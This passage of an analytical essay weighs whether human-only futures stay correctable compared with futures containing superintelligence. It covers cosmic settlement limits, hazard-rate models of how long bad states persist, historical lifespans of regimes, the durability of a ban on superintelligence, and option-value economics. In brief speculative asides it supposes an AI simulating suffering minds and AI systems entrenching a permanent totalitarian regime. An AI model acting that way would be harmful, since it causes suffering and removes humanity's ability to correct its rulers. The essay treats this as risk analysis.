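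How much of the sphere a civilisation could settle depends on its method as well as its speed. A probe that coasts all the way slows down relative to the galaxies around it, so Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, launched at 50% of light speed, get no further than about 4 billion light-years. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, by the physicist Olson (2022), assumes that each newly settled galaxy launches new ships, which keeps the average speed constant. At 50% of light speed, his civilisation would eventually reach 8.3 billion light-years and fill about nine times the volume.

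### How many minds could suffer?

The largest population estimates come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He cites an estimate that advanced nanotechnology could use the resources of one star to perform 10⁴² computing operations a second, and he puts the processing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations a second or less. Dividing the two gives 10²⁵ simulated human minds running at once around a single star. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars by his count, so it could support 10³⁸ such minds.

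With numbers like these, duration hardly matters. If 10²⁵ minds suffered for one hour, they would endure about 10²¹ years of suffering in total. Ten billion people suffering continuously on Earth for a billion years would endure 10¹⁹ years, about a hundredth as much.

Almost all of this depends on the assumption that a computer simulation of a brain has experiences, and so could suffer. Nobody knows whether that is true, so Bostrom gives a second estimate for people who reject it, with ten billion biological humans around an average star. That is about the present population of the Earth, and lower than the first estimate for one star by a factor of 10¹⁵. The supercluster could still hold 10²³ people, over ten trillion times as many as are alive now, but only after a civilisation had spent millions of years settling a great many stars. Astronomical suffering would require that expansion if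 only biological creatures can suffer, but it could happen around one star within hours if digital minds can suffer too.

Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of happy lives. He thought a civilisation capable of settling the supercluster would probably be able to give its inhabitants lives worth living. Such a civilisation might still not do so. His figures only estimate how many minds could exist. Anyone who uses them to estimate suffering has to supply the fraction of those minds that would be miserable, and no observation comes close to determining that fraction.

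### Why distance makes mistakes hard to undo

Messages between stars take years, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) includes this delay among the complications that any interstellar government would face. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes the stronger claim that colonies can no longer act together once signals take a large part of a lifetime, or longer than a culture takes to change. It adds that no conqueror could control anything further away than light travels in his lifetime. AI officials that never die would escape the limit on lifetimes, but they would still have to wait for messages, and over cosmic distances some messages never arrive.

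Olson works this out with a simple budget. Light that leaves today can cover at most about 16.6 billion light-years, his figure for Ord's limit. Ships that travel to a galaxy at distance R, at a fraction v of light speed, use up R/v of this budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the colony and home then uses up another R. The number of messages n that they can ever exchange therefore satisfies

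R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years.

If ships travel at half the speed of light, a colony can send even one message home only if it is within about 5.5 billion light-years. The ships eventually reach 8.3 billion light-years, and 70% of the volume they settle is beyond the range for messages. The people at home will never learn what happens there. They could send early orders to these colonies, but the orders would have to leave before the ships arrived, so they could not respond to anything the colonists had done. At 26% of light speed, half the final volume is too far away to send a message home, and this share approaches seven-eighths as the ships' speed approaches that of light.

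A civilization in the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with one in the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and about 70 with one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster. Within the Local Group, there is no limit on the number of messages, though each would still take time to arrive.

Calling back ships in flight is difficult too. Suppose a civilisation launches probes at 99% of light speed and regrets it a year later. A radio signal would take another 99 years to catch them, and a second fleet at the same speed never would. The signal would work only if the builders had designed the probes to receive and follow it. They might well do so. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines probes that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. So the irreversibility depends partly on what the builders choose before launch.

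If the colonists refuse to obey, someone would have to force them. This would be nearly impossible if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill suggests they may be. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a study of deterrence between hostile civilisations, instead assumes that no defence is completely reliable. Even then, enforcement would be hard, because habitats in the outer reaches of a star system might survive an attack and nobody can verify a distant civilisation's promises without going there. A colony that said it had stopped tormenting its digital minds might be lying, and the home planet could take thousands of years to find out.

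However, distance weakens tyrants as well as reformers, because a cruel ruler can't supervise far colonies. Cultures that can't communicate will probably diverge unless their founders have fixed their values. Olson adds that an AI system that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing from settling places that can never send anything back, so it would presumably not settle them. Expansion is most likely to continue through changes in values if the inhabitants of each galaxy have their own reason to settle the next. Such a civilisation could become very large and impossible to recall, but nobody could be sure that cruelty at its centre would still exist at its edge.

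### How long would it last?

However stable a state of affairs is, something might end it. If the chance that it ends in any given year is a constant k, called the hazard rate, then it survives one year with probability 1 − k, two years with probability (1 − k)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities for every future year gives the expected number of complete years it lasts, 1/k − 1, which is almost exactly 1/k when k is small. With a hazard rate of one in a million per year, a locked-in state would last 999,999 complete years on average.

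A small annual chance of leaving a locked-in state adds up over time, just as a small annual chance of entering one does. How long the state lasts therefore depends on k, and whether it can get so low that the state persists until no civilisation can survive. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that every civilisation must eventually end in a universe dominated by a cosmological constant, the standard form of dark energy. No state would then be strictly permanent, but that limit is so remote that the death of the stars would probably matter first.

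The hazard rate k applies to the end of the suffering, which may come long before the end of the regime. Suppose an AI system simulates suffering creatures in order to learn about evolution. When it has learned enough, or finds a more efficient method that involves no suffering, it stops, although its goals and power are unchanged. A ruler who wants the victims to suffer has no reason to look for a substitute. War, natural disasters, hostile aliens or a change of heart could end either kind of suffering, but suffering that is only a by-product is also likely to end when the process that causes it is no longer useful. Deliberate cruelty should therefore have a lower hazard rate, provided the regimes are equally stable.

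Nobody can measure k for a civilisation that doesn't exist. One informal guess puts it between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion a year, with only about even odds that this range contains the true value. The upper figure comes from engineers' goal of keeping telephone and power networks running 99.999% of the time, but that standard concerns brief interruptions and is weak evidence about the chance of permanent collapse. The lower figure comes from a hunch that an advanced AI system would be much better than people at preventing disasters. If the range is right, a locked-in state would last between 100,000 years and a trillion years on average.

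### Size and duration together

If a bad future expands while it lasts, extra duration counts several times over. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published study. Suppose a civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant fraction s of light speed. After t years it fills a sphere with a volume of (4/3)π(st)³ cubic light-years. With a constant hazard k, the average value of t³ at the moment the state ends is 6/k³. So the expected final volume is

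8πs³/k³ cubic light-years.

Total suffering depends on how long each region stays in the bad state. Adding up the volume over the years the state lasts gives an expected total of 8πs³/k⁴.

If s = 0.5, then 8πs³ = π. With k at 10⁻⁸, the state lasts 100 million years on average, its expected final volume is about 3 × 10²⁴ cubic light-years, and the total over time is about 3 × 10³². With k at 10⁻⁹, the state lasts ten times as long on average, its expected final volume is about 3 × 10²⁷ cubic light-years, and the total is about 3 × 10³⁶, which is ten thousand times as large.

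The formula assumes that suffering is proportional to volume, that matter is evenly spread, that k never changes, and that no aliens get in the way. It also assumes that the state ends everywhere at once, which the speed of light makes impossible if the cause is a decision at the centre. None of this is quite true, and for some values of k it is badly wrong:

- With k at one in 100,000, the average radius would be 50,000 light-years, about that of the Milky Way's disc. Most of the space beyond is empty, so further growth would add very little for a long time.
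- With k much below 10⁻¹⁰, cosmic expansion takes over. At half the speed of light the civilisation can never fill more than about 2.4 × 10³⁰ cubic light-years, on Olson's assumptions. Once it approaches that limit, lasting ten times as long makes the total only about ten times as large.

Aliens could also reduce the figure. MacAskill thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that alien civilisations would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. If he is right, a bad civilisation from Earth might occupy some space that aliens would otherwise have settled, and the harm it adds would depend on how much suffering the aliens would have caused there.

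### Does a small hazard make the worst futures matter less?

A hazard rate above zero seems to strengthen the case for worrying about more ordinary disasters. Suppose two bad futures would cause the same suffering each year. One has a probability of one in a million and would last ten trillion years if nothing ended it. The other has a probability of one in ten and would last ten million years. Multiplying probability by duration makes the first ten times as serious. But if each also has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of being ended early, the first lasts about a billion years on average, while the second is almost unaffected because it would usually run its full length. The second is then about a thousand times as serious as the first.

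In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses similar mathematics to challenge the case for preventing human extinction. He supposes that each century of human life has value v and that humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, and with 0.1% it's worth nearly a thousand times as much. If the value of each century instead grows with the square of time, the total for small r is about 2v/r³, which has the same form as the expected final volume above. People who think extinction risk is very high therefore have reason to expect a short future, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

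Thorstad's reasoning applies to bad futures as much as good ones, since extinction would end the suffering too. At a constant risk of 20% a century, a locked-in tyranny would last only about 450 years on average. But his low figure of 0.1% a century is about one in 100,000 a year, the top of the range guessed above. Anyone who expects lock-in to last already expects the risks Thorstad's pessimists describe to mostly disappear.

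Another problem with using the hazard rate to dismiss the worst futures is that nobody knows what it is. Suppose someone thinks that eight values of k are equally likely: one in 100,000, one in a million, and so on down to one in a trillion. The expected duration is the average of the eight corresponding durations, which is about 139 billion years, and the smallest hazard accounts for nine-tenths of it. It would be a mistake to average the hazards instead, which gives about 1.4 in a million and an average duration of only some 720,000 years.

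The effect is even stronger where the state is expanding freely and the total grows as 1/k⁴. To stop the smaller hazards from dominating, a person would have to consider each tenfold reduction in k more than ten thousand times less likely than the last. Few people could defend that much confidence about something they can't measure. Where only duration counts, or where expansion has reached its limit, a factor of just over ten would be enough, which is easier to believe. So the hazard model weakens the case for worrying about extreme futures if that case assumed they would last forever, but it doesn't remove the case, because a modest chance of a very low hazard restores most of the total. How far a decision should depend on such improbable possibilities is a separate question.

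Because the hazard k is uncertain, estimates of it should also fall the longer a state survives. If k were one in 100,000, a regime would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. An observer who found it still in power then would be almost certain that k was lower. So the longer a tyranny lasted, the less reason its subjects would have to hope for its collapse.

The hazard may really fall too, if the dangerous period comes at the beginning. Carl Sagan called humanity's dangerous period the "time of perils", and Thorstad shows how much its length matters. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 160 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut adds only about a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably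 die out before it reaches safety. Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop so far or so soon. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people from asteroids, but those most worried about extinction think that nearly all the danger comes from human technology.

He explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the risks. Such an institution could keep a bad state of affairs going. It would be most vulnerable while it still had rivals and ruled only one planet, and much safer once it had defeated them and spread to other stars. Assuming a constant hazard would therefore overstate how long it is likely to last when it first takes power, and greatly understate how long it is likely to last if it survives its first few centuries.

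## Are futures without superintelligence really correctable?

The fourth premise of the argument from irreversibility is that human-only futures stay correctable. A long historical record supports this. No empire of the ancient world survives, and the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people, held power for only four years. But the record is much clearer evidence that governments end than that suffering does, and it comes from a world that always had more than one government.

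### Why regimes have fallen

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists the main reasons why past states were unstable. One was the presence of other states. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also weaken a regime just by living better. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

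Rulers also die, and their successors often want something else. In draft excerpts from his chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. Coups and revolts brought down other regimes.

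New technology also disrupts established social orders, though not always for the better. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups, where hierarchy was useful, and probably made them more willing to accept it. A society that keeps changing with technology can therefore lose good values as well as bad ones.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use this list to argue that past instability is weak evidence about the future, since each cause could disappear. They mostly have AGI in mind. But a world government would have no foreign rivals, and medicine might stop rulers from ageing, and neither requires superintelligence.

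### How long states have lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied empires over more than three millennia and found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The 41 empires in the sample lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. A constant risk with that average is about 0.45% a year. At that rate, half of all empires fall within about 150 years, one in a hundred lasts a thousand years, and practically none lasts ten thousand.

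*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a larger study led by Marten Scheffer, found that states become more fragile as they age. It applied survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of death changes over a lifetime, to two databases of premodern states, one of which covers 291 polities. In both, the risk of a state ending rose for two centuries and then stayed high, according to a summary on the website Resilience. Washington State University adds that Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted at most about 300 years, though a few states elsewhere lasted for millennia.

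Neither study gives any sign that a regime becomes safe from collapse once it has survived its first few centuries. This somewhat weakens the fear that a tyranny would only become harder to remove, but every state in these databases shared the world with other states, and none could watch its whole population.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model to simulate the farming states of the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. Larger states have fewer neighbours able to invade them, but they do not last correspondingly longer. All of the largest empires collapse from within, because their populations grow until there are too few elite positions to go round. A modern world state might not share that weakness, so the model shows only that a lack of rivals is not enough to make an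 empire permanent.

What the researchers count as an ending also matters. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, explains that in the strictest version of one of Scheffer's databases, a state ends when it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years. Conquest by a crueller neighbour would therefore count, but the changes after Stalin's death, which spared a great many people, would not, because the Soviet state survived until 1991.

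States last much longer than rulers. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* examines the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. The reigns ended at a constant rate, whatever tensions had built up, and half ended within ten years. Yet rule by emperors lasted more than two thousand years. Subjects therefore had a good chance of outliving the reign of an emperor they hated, but almost no chance of outliving the imperial system.

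### What if tyrants stopped ageing?

If tyrannies soften because new rulers take over, a cure for ageing looks dangerous. Caplan said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if Stalin had never aged, there is an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. The podcast's next guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed.

Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the chance of losing power, to a database of political leaders. He then used it to model a world in which authoritarian leaders did not age. Their average time in power rose by four years, from about 12. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes. A new dictator runs a high risk of losing power, which falls as he gets rid of his competitors and then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the four-year figure, which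 was still unpublished when they wrote, as a reason to doubt that ageing matters as much as Caplan thinks.

The estimate suggests that a human-only future that abolished ageing would still get rid of most of its dictators, because rivals and rebels remove more of them than old age does. It also suggests that natural death has mattered less as a correction than the examples of Stalin and Mao imply.

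Those two examples are unusual, though, because both men were secure enough to die in office. Such rulers have the most to gain from not ageing. An average gain of four years could mean that two dictators in a hundred gain 200 years each and the rest gain nothing. A reply in the discussion of *Against immortality?* makes this objection, arguing that the danger comes from the few dictators who hold power for a very long time.

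Caplan's 80% is still hard to accept. Stalin died about 65 years before the podcast. For an 80% chance of staying in power that long, his risk of losing it would have to have been about 0.34% a year, which is lower than the risk for Arbesman's average empire. An average rule of 16 years (Sandberg's 12 plus four) implies a risk of about 6% a year. Stalin was much safer than the average dictator by 1953, but Caplan's figure requires him to have been about 18 times safer, and to have stayed that safe for another 65 years.

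### When the regime falls and the suffering goes on

The fall of a bad government doesn't guarantee a better one. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, presents data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It distinguishes cases in which a leader loses power but his group keeps it from cases in which the whole group falls. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. Successive changes in one country are not independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of producing another autocracy, the chance of five new autocracies in a row would be one in 32, and enough changes would probably bring a democracy eventually. Democracies can also fail.

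80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* reports that V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies every country before 1849 as autocratic, because so few people could vote. By the time of the article, V-Dem counted 91 democracies, just over half of the countries it covers, though the world was slightly less democratic than 20 years earlier. This gives some support to the premise that futures without superintelligence are correctable, since people did eventually change what had looked like a fixed feature of government. But the change took thousands of years and has since partly reversed.

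Slavery lasted about as long. Hammurabi's laws regulated it in Babylon nearly four thousand years ago, and Mauritania, the last country to abolish it by law, did so only in 1981. The slave-owning states of the ancient world all fell, but their conquerors usually kept slaves too. Britain's Parliament, however, abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833 without a change of regime. Regime change was neither enough to end slavery nor always necessary, so statistics on the lifespans of states are weak evidence of how long such a practice will last.

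Abolition shows that people can correct a very old and profitable cruelty without help from AI. It also shows how slow correction can be. The victims of slavery could at least rebel, escape and describe what had happened to them, whereas victims who can do none of these things depend entirely on other people's sympathy.

Farmed animals are in this position. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed each year for meat rose from around 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. The human population roughly doubled over the same period, so the number killed per person rose from fewer than three a year to about nine. These figures count deaths, not suffering, but DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that factory farming caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. During those fifty years the Soviet bloc collapsed and much of Latin America and eastern Europe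 became democratic, but the number of animals killed kept rising.

Governments already have the power to ban factory farming. But a future is correctable only if there is also a fair chance that people will use such power, and nobody knows whether there is. Fifty years is short compared with the history of slavery, and a later generation may well end factory farming. But if everyone who holds power benefits from a harm and its victims can't object, the harm could continue for a very long time even without a dictator to protect it.

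A tyranny may also end too late. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Ord's distinction between a dark age, which leaves humanity's chances intact once it is over, and a dystopia that ends with humanity more likely to die out or collapse than to recover. Such a dystopia might not be permanent, but its end would not correct anything.

### A world tyranny without superintelligence

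Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He suspects accident, and thinks future tyrants could learn from past failures. To last, a regime has to choose successors who still believe in it. But as long as it has freer rivals, it also has to expose potential successors to foreign ideas or fall dangerously far behind, and those ideas tend to destroy their faith in the regime.

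A world government would escape this dilemma. It could let its economy stagnate without fear of invasion, and its officials would have no richer country to compare it with. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger. The great technological danger, in his view, is anything that solves the problem of succession. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for rulers among the technologies that worry him. He adds genetic testing in a passage from the chapter that he quotes in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, because political orientation is partly heritable and a regime could test people's genes instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. His account does not require AGI at any step, let alone superintelligence.

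He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeats on Econlib (2008). He admits that the estimate involves a lot of guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. The estimate is unconditional, so it includes futures in which somebody builds superintelligence, and the figure for futures without superintelligence might be lower.

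80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. This may be no more optimistic than Caplan's 5% over a thousand years, which comes to about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. Both estimates are rough guesses and they use different definitions of a lasting regime, but they have the same order of magnitude.

Even if Caplan is right, most human-only futures would be free of such regimes most of the time. At his rate, a new one would begin, on average, about 19,500 years after the last one ended. If each lasted 2,000 years on average, the world would be under totalitarian rule about 9% of the time. That is grim, but each regime would eventually end. Premise 4 would be much harder to defend if some of these regimes never ended, because given enough time, a permanent one would almost certainly arise.

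Evolution might prevent a regime run by humans from being permanent. *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* argues that the elite would itself evolve over thousands of generations, and that genetic chance, bad choices of partner and regression to the mean would usually spoil a dynasty's plans within a few generations. But two thousand human generations take around 50,000 years, so the elite's evolution would come too late to help anyone alive at the start. A regime that controlled reproduction might also prevent both this evolution and the dynasty's genetic decline.

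The argument makes an exception for AI rulers that do not evolve. This matters because a ban on superintelligence might still permit AGI, and weaker systems could also strengthen a regime. In a research agenda that 80,000 Hours cites, Allan Dafoe says that advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could support robust totalitarianism. A reliable lie detector would largely solve Caplan's succession problem, since a dictator could promote only true believers. The internet and encryption help dissidents, and Ord accepts that technologies of dissent and control may stay in balance, but he sees a credible chance that those of control will prove stronger.

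In their newer article, 80,000 Hours write that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism involve advanced AI. If so, a future that gave up advanced AI in general would be considerably more correctable than Caplan feared.

### A society that can change its mind can repeal a ban

People today can ban superintelligence, but they can't choose a human-only future, because that would mean deciding for every later generation that superintelligence is never built. If later generations are free to correct what they inherit, they are also free to repeal the ban, so the more open a future is, the less anyone can rely on it to remain without superintelligence.

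A small yearly chance of failure adds up over time for a ban, just as it does for lock-in. If a ban has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it has a 63% chance of lapsing within a century. The table shows how this changes with the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of lapse | Fails within 100 years | Fails within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

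Nobody knows which row is right. If bans were as durable as Arbesman's average empire, about 37% would fail within a century. A worldwide ban might be less durable, since it fails if any capable country leaves. With 20 such countries, each with an independent one-in-2,000 chance of leaving each year, the ban's chance of failing is again about 1% a year.

Japan offers a partial precedent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recount that it almost completely gave up guns while it was fairly isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared well-equipped foreigners. Japan's restraint lasted a long time, but it depended on no one arriving with better weapons. Under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, each country would similarly have to trust that no other was secretly developing it.

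Cheaper computing would make the ban harder to enforce over time. Suppose that building superintelligence would now take $100 billion worth of hardware, which would be difficult to hide. If the price of computation fell tenfold every decade, which is within the historical range, equivalent hardware would cost $1 million after fifty years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary businesses, not just a few enormous data centres. Better algorithms would further reduce the hardware needed. The enforcers could also try to stop progress in chips and software, but they would then be controlling a much larger part of the economy.

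The yearly chance that the ban lapses could also fall. A rule that has held for generations may become a taboo, and the companies that once wanted to build superintelligence might disappear. A lapse also wouldn't always lead to superintelligence, because a government could restore the ban in time. Still, the ban has to work every year, because it fails if anyone builds superintelligence even once.

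Some lapses in the ban would be good. If later researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely and an informed public voted to allow it, repealing the ban would be an example of the correctability treated as valuable in premise 4. A country breaking the ban to win a war would not be. The 1% in the calculation covers both kinds of lapse, so it overstates the danger if many lapses would be informed decisions, though it doesn't overstate the chance that the future stops being human-only.

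### Enforcement as a form of lock-in

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could try to push the yearly chance that someone builds it close to zero, using permanent surveillance or a world authority. If they succeeded, one important aspect of the future would become much more predictable, so the ban would itself be a lock-in by the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*.

Caplan's warning applies to this plan. On Econlib, he says he finds it particularly scary that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He says anyone who wants to unite the world against a threat should consider whether unification is the greater threat. He was writing about global catastrophic risks in general, and he believes people underrate moderation and inaction. Moving to another country is one of the oldest ways for people to correct the government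 they live under, and Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that the subjects of a world government could not escape bad policies this way.

80,000 Hours accepts that totalitarians could capture a strong international body, as they have captured democratic states. It also thinks that controlling dangerous technologies may require such a body, and is unsure how to weigh the two risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a world inspectorate cuts the yearly chance of a lapse from 1% to 0.1%, but adds a 0.1% yearly chance that someone captures it and uses it to rule the world. The chance of at least one of these happening within a century is about 18%, compared with a 63% chance of a lapse without the inspectorate. But about half of that 18% comes from the risk of world tyranny, which the inspectorate was supposed to help humanity avoid.

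Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that any civilisation that wants to survive has to stop people from using weapons that could destroy it, and that this may require extensive surveillance. If so, a ban on superintelligence would add less surveillance than it seems to and deserve less of the blame for it, which partly answers Caplan. But it also means that human-only futures may need surveillance whether or not people worry about AI, which makes it harder to defend the premise that these futures would stay correctable.

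A better answer is to keep the lock-in narrow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A ban on one technology could in principle leave taxes, borders, religion and the treatment of animals open to change. Inspectors who are allowed to examine only computer hardware are also less of a threat than a world police force, though it is unclear how narrow their powers could stay if the hardware becomes cheap and common.

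Even a narrow ban will probably lapse eventually if voters can repeal it. Forbidding repeal would permanently settle one of the largest decisions humanity could face. Constitutions often take a middle course by requiring large majorities and long delays to change a basic rule. A ban with similar requirements might move from the first row of the table to the second and still be open to correction, but it would then have better than even odds of failing within a thousand years.

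## How much weight should irreversibility add to a small chance of vast suffering?

Defenders of the argument from irreversibility can grant that human-only futures may contain cruelties that last for centuries, and that a ban on superintelligence may fail. They can reply that a disaster with superintelligence would still be far harder to undo. This reply depends on premise 5, that irreversible and extreme losses deserve heavy weight in a decision even when they are improbable.

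Permanence can make a loss count for more in two ways. It prolongs the harm, and it stops people from acting on anything they learn later. A prisoner serving life suffers for longer than one serving ten years, and that would matter even if the court knew every fact at the trial. If new evidence might later clear him, a sentence that nobody can revoke is worse still, because the court couldn't free him.

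Even suffering that people stop is partly permanent, because rescuers who free a victim can't remove the years of pain. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs in only one direction. Calling a bad future reversible therefore means only that people could prevent the rest of it. Sunstein contrasts the economist's interest in keeping choices open with an idea from environmental ethics, that some losses are different in kind from others. Victims who knew nobody would ever rescue them would despair, and this might make permanent suffering different in kind. But their despair would be further suffering, which belongs in the estimate of the harm along with its duration.

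### Keeping a choice open

The standard treatment of lost choices comes from two 1974 papers on the environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain outcomes as certain. The French economist Claude Henry independently worked on the same problem in the other paper. Both papers concern a decision-maker who can take an irreversible step now or wait and learn more. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of waiting that comes from being able to use the new information. It is a form of option value, the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open while one learns more.

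The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the farmland would be worth but not the value of the forest, which might contain valuable genetic information. If the government waits and then keeps the forest, it gets 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If it waits and then clears the forest, it gets 140 either way. A government that learns the forest's value before deciding will keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, so it gets 320 or 140. At even odds, that averages 230, compared with 190 for a promise to keep the forest forever.

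The government gains from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime. As the OECD puts it, ignorance that nobody can resolve gives no reason for delay.

Henry's result, now known as the irreversibility effect, is that a rational person who expects to know more later will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this with choices about portfolios and investments, and found that their subjects behaved as Henry predicted. This caution follows from ordinary expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, once waiting is an option. It therefore requires no special principle about catastrophes and no unusual dislike of risk.

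### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 98% chance of a good outcome worth 10 and a 2% chance of a permanent disaster worth −100. These figures are purely illustrative. The expected value of building now is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8.

People can instead wait one period, which makes any outcome worth only 0.95 times as much. If they learn for certain by then which outcome to expect, they will build only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.98 × 10 = 9.31. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a period later, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 7.8 = 7.41.

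The table compares this with two variations. In one, people can end the disaster, and the total loss is 5. In the other, the good outcome is worth nothing, as it might be on an extreme suffering-focused view.

| Case | Build now | Wait and learn everything | Wait and learn nothing | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disaster | 7.8 | 9.31 | 7.41 | 0 |
| Disaster that people can end at a cost of 5 | 9.7 | 9.31 | 9.22 | 0 |
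| Good outcome worth nothing | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, full learning raises the value of waiting from 7.41 to 9.31, a gain of 1.90. Delay reduces that gain by 0.39, so the net advantage over building now is 1.51. In the second row, where a mistake can be repaired with little loss, it's better to build at once and fix what goes wrong. Building now remains the better choice even when the loss from ending the disaster is larger, as long as it stays below 24.5.

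The first row doesn't support giving up superintelligence for good, because never building is worth 0, which is less than building now and much less than waiting. With these payoffs, someone who could learn nothing more should prefer never building only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 9%. Option value is a reason to delay, but giving up superintelligence permanently would need further reasons.

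An extreme suffering-focused view can supply it, as the third row shows. Someone who gives the good outcome no value will refuse to build a superintelligence no matter what research reveals, because even one certain to be safe would be worth nothing to them, so option value in that row is zero. The refusal comes entirely from that person's values. They would refuse even if the disaster were brief, because building would still risk harm with no possible gain.

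Evidence matters more when the values are less extreme. If the good outcome is worth between 0 and about 2, a person should not build without further knowledge, but should build later if research shows that it is safe. If it is worth more than about 41, the person should build at once, even though research could fully settle whether it is safe, because waiting would lose more value than avoiding the disaster would save. A cost-benefit study of forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, found a similar pattern. Quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but it mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued the forest.

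### Counting permanence twice

The −100 in the example already accounts for the disaster being permanent. Suppose the suffering amounts to −5 in each period, and each period counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before. The total over all time is −5/(1 − 0.95), or −100. If people can stop the suffering after one period, the total is only −5, which is the figure for repair in the second row.

The disaster's length was the reason for changing its value from −5 to −100. Adding another −100 because the disaster is irreversible would count that length twice, and would make building now seem to be worth only 5.8.

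Option value can lead to the same error. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it is not a separate benefit if the analyst has correctly allowed for what people may learn. They describe it as a correction for the common mistake of replacing every uncertain quantity with its average, which ignores that later decisions can respond to news. An analyst who has made that mistake can correct it by subtracting the option value from the estimated value of the irreversible step. The comparison of 7.8 with 9.31 doesn't need this correction because it already accounts for later learning.

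Counting the value of learning twice can reverse a decision. Suppose research would detect only 15% of coming disasters. Waiting is then worth about 7.70, of which 0.29 comes from learning, while building now is worth 7.8. Someone who adds the 0.29 again gets 7.98 and wrongly decides to wait.

Permanence affects the decision in two ways, and each should be counted once. Duration affects the size of the harm, and the loss of later choices affects the comparison between acting and waiting. The two are connected because the 1.90 gained from full learning is the expected harm that learning allows people to avoid (0.95 × 0.02 × 100). If the disaster ended early enough to do only half as much harm, learning about it in advance would be worth half as much, with no further adjustment.

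### Can people learn without building?

In the first row of the table, research that gives no false alarms only has to detect about 21% of coming disasters to make waiting worthwhile. But it has to work without superintelligence, which may not be possible.

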